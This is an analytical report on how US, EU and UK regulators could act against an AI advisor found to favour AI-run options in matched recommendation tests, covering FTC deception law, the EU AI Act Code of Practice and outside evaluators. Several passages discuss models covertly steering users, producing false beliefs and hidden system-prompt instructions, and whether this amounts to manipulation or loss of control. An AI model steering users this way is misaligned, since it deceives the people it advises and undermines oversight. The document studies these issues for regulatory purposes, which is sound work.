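Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC has separate tests for unfairness and deception. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Something is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim fooled any particular customer, as Free Press (2026) notes, and misleading even a small share of customers can be enough, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

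The 60% finding wouldn't meet this test by itself, because it doesn't show that the developer claimed anything. If the developer had advertised "unbiased advice", the finding would be good evidence that the claim was false, and the FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters to buyers. It wouldn't matter that the customer was a public office. For example, the FTC's settlement with Evolv over its claims for AI weapons scanners let some schools cancel their contracts.

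A practice can be unfair without a false claim, but it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The options in the benefits-office test are equally good, so an office that follows the leaning advice loses nothing, which makes the test weak evidence of injury.

An agency could fix this by gradually raising the price of the AI-run option in its tests. Suppose the advisor still picks that option half the time when it costs 6% more than a $500,000 staff-run service. A sound advisor would never recommend paying the extra $30,000 for no added benefit, so offices that followed this one would lose an average of $15,000 each, or $15 million across 1,000 offices. The FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, and an office can't easily avoid a tilt that doesn't show in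 a single answer. The developer might reply that the office could have asked a second chatbot, or that the advisor does far more good than harm.

Even if the FTC won, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It would normally obtain an order to stop, and the company could then face penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. A later commission can also set aside an order, as the FTC did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026).

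### Company records and state attorneys general

Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer written questions for a market study without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies with consumer chatbots, asking about safety practices, data handling and how they make money. According to PPC Land, the inquiry focused on children's safety.

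A similar order could ask for system prompts, internal tests for bias and the number of people who ask for career advice, which outside auditors usually can't get. But these studies can be slow. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot would change many times in that period. The law also allows the FTC to demand annual reports, which would suit a recurring audit better.

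State attorneys general enforce their own laws against deceptive practices and can usually demand documents before they sue. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues told the FTC that AI companies may be legally accountable for their public statements about their models. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over discriminatory outcomes from a model that screened applicants.

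States can often impose a penalty for a first violation. Colorado's maximum is $20,000 per violation, and each misled consumer can count as a separate violation, so misleading 1,000 consumers could in theory cost a developer $20 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much over a ten-point lean, but the threat would give the developer a reason to settle.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

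The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers only what businesses do to consumers. It therefore covers the school-leaver but not the benefits manager, who is buying for a public office. An auditor could adapt the test to paid courses by matching AI courses with equally good courses in other fields, and might again find that the advisor picks the AI course 60% of the time.

A national authority could call this a misleading action if the developer had given false information, or a misleading omission if it had hidden something the average consumer needed to know, including a commercial purpose that isn't obvious from the context. The authority could also argue that the developer had fallen below "professional diligence", the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader. This argument would be easier to make if the industry had an accepted test for lean, since a developer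 that never ran it would look careless.

In each case, the practice must also be likely to change what the average consumer decides to buy. The course test measures how often students would hear "AI", but not how many would enrol because of it. A question about which career to choose might fall outside the directive if it involves no course or other purchase.

The authority wouldn't have to prove intent. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for a subscription. The court held that an honest mistake affecting a single person could still be a misleading practice. Authorities can also require a trader to prove its factual claims, and can treat the claims as false if it can't. When several countries act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's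 annual turnover in those countries.

The UK has similar tests but a more powerful regulator. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court, though the company can appeal. The CMA can impose a fine for a first offence, whereas the FTC usually has to wait for a second.

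### Own products, broken promises and a general tilt

What an agency must prove depends on the kind of lean:

| What the audit finds | US deception | US unfairness | EU and UK consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor favours its developer's own products | Customers reasonably thought the advice was independent, and the hidden preference mattered to them | Following the advice cost customers money, and they couldn't reasonably have avoided it | A hidden commercial purpose was likely to change what consumers bought |
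| The advisor breaks a public promise of impartiality | The promise was false, or the developer had no good evidence for it | The same injury, though the deception case would be easier | The promise was false and likely to change what consumers bought |
| The advisor has an undisclosed general tilt toward AI | The marketing implied neutral advice, and the tilt mattered to customers | The same injury, which a test with equally good options can't show | Carelessness or a misleading omission was likely to change what consumers bought |

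Agencies have already won cases over hidden commercial preferences. LendEDU, a US website that compared student loans and other financial products, presented its rankings as objective while selling higher positions to lenders. It paid $350,000 to settle with the FTC in 2020.

The Australian case against the hotel-search site Trivago is even closer to a lean audit, because it depended on how an algorithm chose its recommendations. Trivago's advertising suggested that it would help people find the cheapest room, but its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it. In 66.8% of listings, it put a more expensive offer above a cheaper one. A court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in 2022. An auditor who found a chatbot favouring its developer's software over equally good rivals would have similar evidence. The auditor would still need to show that users thought the advice was independent,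 because they might expect ChatGPT to speak well of OpenAI.

A clear promise of impartiality would be easier to enforce. Sayyed (2026) describes it as settled that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The FTC acted against IntelliVision for claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. It also acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. If a developer promised an even split and an audit found 60%, the audit could serve as the same kind of evidence, though the ten-point gap is much smaller than Workado's 45 points.

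Most developers make vaguer promises. Anthropic has marketed Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". An agency couldn't tell from either slogan how an advisor should choose between software and staff. A model specification may contain a more precise promise, but the agency would have to show that the promise influenced customers, and few customers have read a specification.

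A general tilt toward AI is the hardest kind of lean for consumer-protection agencies to act against, since the developer may have promised nothing and sold nothing. A theory the FTC proposed in July 2026 could help. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have implicitly promised the best answers their technology allows, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving its users. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the statement treats accuracy as what users expect unless the company clearly tells them otherwise. It also cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.

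The proposal focuses on ideological goals, but its reasoning would also cover a hidden instruction to recommend AI services. It probably wouldn't cover a tilt that a model picked up accidentally from its training text, because the FTC exempts "hallucinations", errors that come from the limits of the technology, and concentrates on deliberate design choices. The 60% finding could have either cause, so the FTC would need the developer's prompts and training records to tell which.

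The attorneys general warn against a blanket exemption because developers may learn to prevent hallucinations, and leaving them in would then be a design choice. The same argument could apply to a lean that repeated audits find. A developer could say that the first finding of 60% surprised it. If the next audit found 60% again, and the developer could have corrected the lean cheaply, an agency could argue that the developer had chosen to keep it.

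The proposal has little legal force for now. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on it (FTC, 2026), but no final version seems to have followed. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools. A court would still have to decide whether advertising a chatbot as helpful implies a promise of neutral advice.

The proposal also suggests that Section 5 overrides state laws that would make a company deceive its customers. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can override state law. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the usual grounds for overriding state law fit the FTC Act poorly. Until a court rules otherwise, states can probably keep bringing their own deception cases.

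### Two official tests of political answers

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has already run something close to a lean audit. Before the national election of October 29, 2025, it compared the voting advice of ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with two established online voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. *AP warns* (2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot.

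The 56% doesn't prove a lean on its own, because two popular parties should come first fairly often. They won 46 of the 150 seats, or about 31%, which suggests that 56% was too high if the test resembled the electorate. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, which is stronger evidence of a lean. This test compares the advice with the user's own aims, and an agency could test careers advice in the same way.

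The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. It said the problem came from how chatbots work, not from deliberate bias, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. That explanation could protect a developer under the FTC's proposed approach. It would not be a defence under the EU directive, but consumer law is a poor fit anyway because a vote isn't a purchase. The authority doesn't seem to have published a repeat of the test, so its figures can't show whether the advice has improved.

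Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used a much weaker test in July 2025. Someone had asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. Bailey sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking whether they had trained their chatbots to distort history "while advertising themselves to be neutral", as quoted in Reason. He justified the letters by citing his office's authority over fraud and false advertising.

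One ranking question with no agreed right answer can't show a lean. Bailey's letters treated a low ranking for Trump as evidence of distortion, so the official making the accusation also set the benchmark. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the letters as a pressure campaign. Bailey has since left office, and no lawsuit seems to have followed. But answering a state's demand takes time and legal fees, even if the accusation is baseless.

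### What financial advisers owe their clients

Financial regulators can act against an adviser who has made no false claim. US investment advisers must act in their clients' interests and either remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers have a similar duty. The UK went further in 2013 and banned investment advisers from taking commission on the products they recommend to ordinary investors.

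British regulators have also audited the advice itself. In 2012 they sent mystery shoppers on 231 visits to six large banks and other firms. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits and failed to gather enough information in another 15%. Regulators later fined Santander UK £12.4 million for failings the exercise had helped uncover. An agency could do the same with chatbots at much lower cost, but it would need a rule requiring suitable advice, and there is generally no such rule for careers and software advice.

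In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules, since withdrawn, for brokers and investment advisers that use AI and other predictive technology with investors. The rules were meant to stop firms from using it to steer investors in ways that helped the firm and hurt the investor, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to look for such conflicts of interest in their own systems, then eliminate them or neutralise their effects.

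Under the proposal, a broker would have had to act if its chatbot picked the broker's own fund 60% of the time over equally good rivals, regardless of what the broker's advertising said. The proposal would have done less about a general tilt toward AI shares, since that is a conflict of interest only if the firm profits from it. It also wouldn't have covered a school-leaver using an ordinary chatbot.

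The financial industry objected strongly. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained of broad and prescriptive burdens, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others in June 2025, and its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) confirms that the agency doesn't intend to issue a final version. To try again, the SEC would have to propose a new rule and take new comments, according to Swan and Appelman's *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025).

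### Do agencies have the staff?

Consumer agencies employ many lawyers and relatively few people who could design a test of a language model. They also have to deal with scams, fake reviews and hidden fees, which do more obvious harm than a ten-point lean.

The shortage is real, but it matters less for this audit than for most work on AI, because one round of questions costs little and an agency could pay a university or an accredited firm to run it. The agency's own staff could then focus on demanding records and building the legal case, which outsiders can't do. It would still need a few people who can tell a good test from a bad one, since the developer's experts would attack every weakness in court.

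The FTC has run a recurring product test before. From 1967 to 1987, its own laboratory used machines to measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. Manufacturers learned to make cigarettes that scored well on the machines, partly by adding tiny air holes to the filters, but smokers inhaled more deeply or blocked the holes with their fingers. In 2008, the FTC withdrew its support for the method. An agency can keep a test going for decades, but it has to keep checking that the results match what people get. For an AI advisor, that means changing some of the questions and testing the consumer app.

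### Could officials punish answers they dislike?

The Missouri letters show that this danger is real. The FTC's proposal raises the same concern, because its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies could violate consumer law by training chatbots not to discriminate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) warn that a future commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines.

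FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues for involving the agency because people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance, which makes the integrity of these systems a consumer-protection issue. That is a good reason to act against hidden steering, but it doesn't make officials good judges of disputed political questions.

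A label-swap test reduces the danger because officials don't have to decide which answer is true. An agency could publish its method before seeing any results, test for tilts both toward and away from AI, and have outsiders ask the questions. Officials could still choose which companies to test, unless the agency tested every product above a certain number of users. Even then, prosecutors would normally choose which findings to pursue.

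Political pressure could also discourage an agency from acting against a lean. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the final policy should advance President Trump's goal of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". An agency with that goal has little reason to penalise chatbots for recommending too much AI. State attorneys general and European authorities could act without the FTC, which is one advantage of having several enforcers.

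An ambitious agency also risks losing its powers. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary foods to children on television. The *Washington Post* mocked the FTC as a "great national nanny", and Congress reduced the agency's powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

### Free speech and a model's outputs

The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that the First Amendment also protects choosing what a model learns and how it answers, and that users have their own right to receive its answers. On this view, ordering the advisor brought down from 60% to 50% would be like ordering a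 newspaper to balance its opinion pages.

Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that answers from Character.AI's chatbot were protected speech. A developer that hadn't chosen or even noticed a lean might also struggle to defend it as editorial judgement, although users could still claim a right to hear the answers.

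Free-speech law gives much less protection to misleading advertising than to editorial choices. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements and leaving editorial choices alone. That reply is convincing for a broken promise, because the agency can order the developer to stop making the claim without changing the advice. It is fairly convincing for hidden promotion of the developer's own products, which resembles ordinary selling. It is weakest for a general tilt toward AI, because a sincere but overenthusiastic view of automation is an opinion anyone may hold.

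An agency could respond to a general tilt by requiring disclosure. Public Knowledge and its co-authors think courts might accept a duty to publish purely factual information, such as a model's existing system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. They are more doubtful about requiring benchmark results, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are supposed to. But they think benchmarks could help check claims that developers have already made.

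A court would be more likely to make a developer publish a factual test result, such as "This model chose the AI-run option in 60% of 1,000 matched pairs", than a judgement the developer might dispute, such as "This model is biased toward AI". The agency could avoid this problem by publishing the finding itself, as the Dutch authority did, provided that it didn't threaten to punish the developer for protected speech.

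## What would the EU Code of Practice require of a developer whose model leans?

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI can apply even if the developer made no false claim and no customer lost money. But their safety duties cover only "systemic" risks, and a ten-point lean in advice about benefits software probably isn't one. The developer makes that judgement first, so it could often decide that the lean in the 60% finding is too minor to count and lawfully leave the advice as it is.

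### Who follows the Code, and what signing means

The AI Act's safety duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add models with an equivalent impact. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

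*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The last three develop ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which together received about nine in ten web visits to generative-AI sites. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

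A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Even if a developer follows the Code, the Commission could find that it had handled a lean badly. The Act gives a "presumption of conformity" only to developers that comply with European harmonised standards, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*. Until such a standard exists, developers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that following it isn't "conclusive evidence". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both state that following the Code creates the presumption, which conflicts with the Act's text.

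The Code's text dates from July 10, 2025, and the Commission doesn't seem to have amended it, since its page for the Code mentions no later version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published in October 2026, describes the same measures as the original on who manages risk inside a company. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the Commission's AI Office can encourage a review of the Code, so a future version could deal with leaning advice directly.

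### Is a lean a systemic risk?

The Code takes its three essential characteristics of systemic risk from the Act. The risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

A lean can spread at scale. A careers website, a bank's help desk and a benefits office can all use products built on the same model, and each product may inherit the model's lean.

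Whether the impact is significant depends on what one counts. In the earlier example, offices that followed the leaning advisor lost an average of $15,000 each. Even 100,000 such offices would lose only $1.5 billion in total, less than 0.01% of the EU's annual economic output. But under the Act, a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole also count. A lean that drew many students away from nursing could matter far more than the price of software, though nobody has measured such an effect.

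The link to high-impact capabilities is the hardest to show. The salary tilt that Trabelsi and colleagues measured was about as large in models with downloadable weights as in closed ones. Downloadable models aren't all weak, but the result is no evidence that the lean grows with capability. If a small model that runs on a laptop leans as much as the market leader, the developer can argue that the lean is unrelated to advanced capabilities. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

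The best reply is that the developer has confused a risk with one of its sources. The Code lists propensities as possible sources of systemic risk, including discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and misalignment with human intent. Weak models have these faults too, often to a greater degree, so the drafters can't have meant to exclude every fault that weak models share. On this view, the systemic risk is that millions of people follow leaning advice because an advanced model gives it convincingly. A weak model with the same lean would attract few users and persuade few people.

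In the extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the same recital also mentions models whose reach gives them a significant impact on the market. That helps explain why the Act might cover a model, but the definition of systemic risk still requires a link to the model's capabilities. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability thresholds to identify systemic risks, which would leave more room to consider a model's propensities.

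On current evidence, the developer has the stronger case. An auditor could test the developer's argument by giving people equally slanted advice from a weak model and an advanced one, then comparing how many followed it. If the advanced model changed far more decisions, the risk would look much more specific to advanced capabilities.

### Manipulation, loss of control and concentration of power

Signatories must always analyse four specified risks, so a lean could also enter the process as part of one of them. Two of the four, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, have little to do with everyday advice. The other two are harmful manipulation and loss of control.

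Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". It involves targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The definition emphasises influence that people can't reasonably detect. A lean fits that part well, because nobody can detect a ten-point tilt from a single recommendation.

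The Code's glossary also helps the auditor because its definition of deception doesn't require intent. It covers behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others". A model that exaggerates salaries more for AI jobs than for other jobs arguably fits this definition, as does an advisor that repeatedly presents the AI-run option as better than an equally good alternative.

But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody is pursuing a goal. An accidental lean from training data has no strategy behind it, and the advisor isn't targeting the benefits manager, who asked for the advice. "Enabling" also suggests that the drafters were mainly worried about people using a model to manipulate others. This seems the more natural reading, so an unintended lean probably falls outside the definition. A hidden instruction to favour the developer's own products would fit the definition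 much better, although the developer could still dispute the scale of the harm.

Existing tests for manipulation may therefore miss leans. Google's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) presents a method for assessing both the process of manipulation and its outcomes, whereas a lean audit records only which option the model recommends. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public dashboard that covers the Code's risks and includes tests with harmful requests about manipulation. A manager's question about benefits software isn't a harmful request, so such tests wouldn't reveal a lean in the answer.

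Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code names misalignment with human intent as one possible cause, and an advisor that ignores a manager's stated aims is misaligned in a small way. But the manager can still close the chat, and the developer can still change the model. The argument for treating a lean as a loss-of-control risk would be stronger if several audits in a row showed that the developer had tried to remove the lean and failed.

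Signatories must also consider risks beyond the four specified ones. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. If advisors steadily steer public offices toward services that a few AI companies sell, those companies could gain influence over how the state works. This risk probably best describes what could go wrong with a general tilt toward AI. It is also the slowest to develop and the hardest to trace to one model, and the developer may drop it from the list after deciding that it lacks the three essential characteristics.

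The drafters disagreed about how much weight such risks should get. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those equally concerned with fundamental rights. They compromised, and the four specified risks mostly reflect the first group's concerns.

A lean in crisis advice would be easier to call systemic than one in careers advice. A model that recommended force too readily to several governments could do enormous harm even if few people used it, and the Code's definition of manipulation mentions high-stakes decision-makers. An auditor would still have to show that the advice was wrong for the crisis, which the studies of nuclear and military decisions couldn't do.

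Lawyers will disagree about many of these cases. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, says many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). Under the Code, signatories are to resolve doubts in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. This standard probably favours the developer when the lean is accidental, ten points in size and limited to software advice.

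### Following the finding through the Code

If a university published the 60% finding about a signatory's flagship model and the developer accepted the measurement, the developer would make the first decision at every step in the table. The AI Office can question those decisions later. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

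| Duty | When the finding would trigger it | Could the developer lawfully do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify systemic risks (Measure 2.1) | The finding is relevant to a possible systemic risk | No, but it may conclude that the lean isn't systemic |
| Monitor the model after release (Measure 3.5) | The lean could affect whether a systemic risk is acceptable | Monitoring must continue, but it needn't track a lean that has no bearing on a systemic risk |
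| Reassess the safety framework (Measure 1.3) | The finding gives reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy is materially undermined | No; without such grounds, it can wait for the yearly assessment |
| Update the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | The finding gives reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the risks being acceptable is materially undermined | No; without such grounds, it can wait until a regular update is due |
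| Apply the acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | The lean is part of an identified systemic risk | No, but it writes the criteria |
| Reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model (Measure 4.2) | The risk fails the criteria | No |

The source of a finding affects how easily the developer can dismiss it at the first step. A university paper counts only as relevant information about the model. The Code separately requires signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Office belongs to that network and helped run one of its joint tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A joint finding from the network would therefore carry more weight than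 the same finding from one university. It is less clear whether a report from a single member, such as the UK institute, would count the same way.

The developer must consider a finding that its model leans if the finding is relevant, but doesn't have to agree with it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that the Code doesn't connect its four specified risks to particular capabilities and propensities. The developer therefore decides whether a lean in the model's advice is related to manipulation, one of the four risks. It should record that decision, because signatories must document the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request.

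The developer also can't avoid the issue by replacing the model. When signatories identify a new model's risks, they must consider relevant information about similar models. A finding about this spring's version could therefore matter for the autumn release, even if nobody still uses the spring version.

A developer that runs the finished product itself has to monitor the model there too. OpenAI, for example, has to monitor its models in ChatGPT as well as through the API. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories how analysing real use of a model can support this monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A developer could use such an analysis to count how many people ask for career advice and how often the model suggests AI.

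### What counts as a change

A safety framework sets out how the developer manages systemic risk across all its models, while a Model Report explains to the AI Office why one model's risks are acceptable. The Code gives a material change in a model's propensities as one reason to revisit either document.

That makes a recurring audit more useful than a single one. If the advisor has always picked the AI-run option 60% of the time, the developer can say nothing has changed. If it picked that option 50% of the time in spring and 60% in autumn, the audit has documented a change in propensity. The developer could still argue that a ten-point change isn't material or doesn't affect a systemic risk.

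A single finding could also matter if it exposed a gap in the developer's own tests. Signatories must update a Model Report when new evidence suggests that their risk assessment is materially inaccurate. If the developer had justified releasing its model by telling the AI Office that it never slants advice covertly, the 60% finding would undermine that justification, and the developer would have to repeat the full risk assessment. The deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time", but a developer that is deliberately changing the model must finish before releasing the change.

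For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one. A published finding could remove the third exemption, because the developer could no longer say it didn't know about the lean.

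A Model Report would also help explain the lean. It must contain the system prompt and the model specification, and the AI Office receives it without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. If the developer had told its model to favour AI services, the instruction should appear in the report. The report also includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but five would reveal very little about a lean. A neutral advisor would pick the AI-run option in at least three of five cases 50% of the time, and the leaning one 68% of the time. The AI Office would need the full results or the larger sample that it can request.

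### Who sets the limit

If the developer accepts that the lean is part of a systemic risk, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it does this using measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may also include its propensities.

A developer could define its manipulation tiers solely by how persuasive its model can be when told to persuade. The 60% finding would then not affect the model's tier, because it measures what the model does without that instruction. Another developer could set a tier at a 20-point lean in matched choices, and the same finding would put the model halfway to that tier. Both approaches seem compatible with the Code, provided that the developer justifies its criteria and includes a safety margin.

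*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms it doesn't control. Developers partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions they made. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. It could show which developers have set any limit on a model's lean.

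The Code has provisions meant to separate this judgement from the company's commercial interests. One way to comply is to have an executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor how the company manages risk, with a board committee overseeing the work. The separation is useful here because a head of product might not object to an advisor that recommends buying AI.

Under the Code, a developer that decides a risk is unacceptable must reduce the risk and assess it again before proceeding, and must restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The response must be proportionate, and withdrawing a popular model over a ten-point lean would not be. Rewriting the system prompt or retraining the model, then testing it again, would normally be enough.

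The fact that rival advisors lean just as much would be a poor reason for a developer to invoke a "marginal-risk" clause. Some safety frameworks contain these clauses, which deal with whether a developer may proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. Signatories and the AI Office discussed them at the July meeting. According to CADE, the AI Office emphasised that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

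### Outside evaluators under Appendix 3.5

Appendix 3.5 gives outsiders a more formal role than the university had in this example, where it chose its own test. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. A signatory can skip this if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it searches early and still can't find anyone qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

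Evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, secure ways of handling information, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they see. The developer has to give them adequate access, staff support, computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, evaluators also receive the system prompt and relevant training data, which could help them find the cause of a lean.

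The standards for these tests suit a lean audit well. The Code's examples of good practice include large enough samples, adequate statistical power, varied prompts and keeping test questions out of training data. Evaluators must also test the model the way people are expected to use it, so a test that ignored the consumer app could fall short.

An evaluator's report is the most reliable way for a finding to reach the AI Office. The developer must include any available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose these evaluators. The evaluators keep control over publication.

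But the developer must commission tests only for systemic risks. It could hire an evaluator to measure how well the model persuades people without testing whether its advice is balanced. The evaluator could propose adding the benefits-office test, since the Code requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but Appendix 3.5 doesn't oblige the developer to accept that test.

### When a lean becomes a serious incident

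Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. The deadline is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The 60% finding is a pattern across many answers, with no particular event or victim, so it isn't a serious incident. But the advice could lead to one. Suppose a benefits office buys the software its AI advisor recommended, and the software unlawfully rejects disabled applicants. The model's developer would have to report this if it had good reason to suspect that the model's advice had led, even indirectly, to the breach.

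The developer's report would eventually need an analysis of the root cause, and the lean might explain little. If the model recommended "AI-run" to 60 offices in every 100 instead of 50, the lean would account for only about one in six of those recommendations. The faulty software would probably be the main cause. Reporting the incident would not be an admission of wrongdoing.

### The ban on manipulative systems

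Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Unlike the Code, it applies to AI systems of any size and to companies that never signed anything. It also covers companies that build on another developer's model. The duties for general-purpose models usually don't apply to these companies, because a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

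The prohibition applies only if all of its strict conditions hold. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must lead people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

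An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a developer can't defend itself merely by saying it never meant to change anyone's behaviour. The condition about techniques is harder to meet by accident. An auditor might argue that "purposefully" applies only to "manipulative", so a system could use deceptive techniques without anyone intending it to. Even then, a model's tilt towards one option doesn't look much like a technique.

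The 60% finding does not meet the harm requirement either, because the options in the test are equally good. The price test would show a loss, but $15,000 per office might not count as significant. Velez and colleagues' covert campaign came closer to a purposeful technique because it relied on a hidden instruction, but it barely changed opinion.

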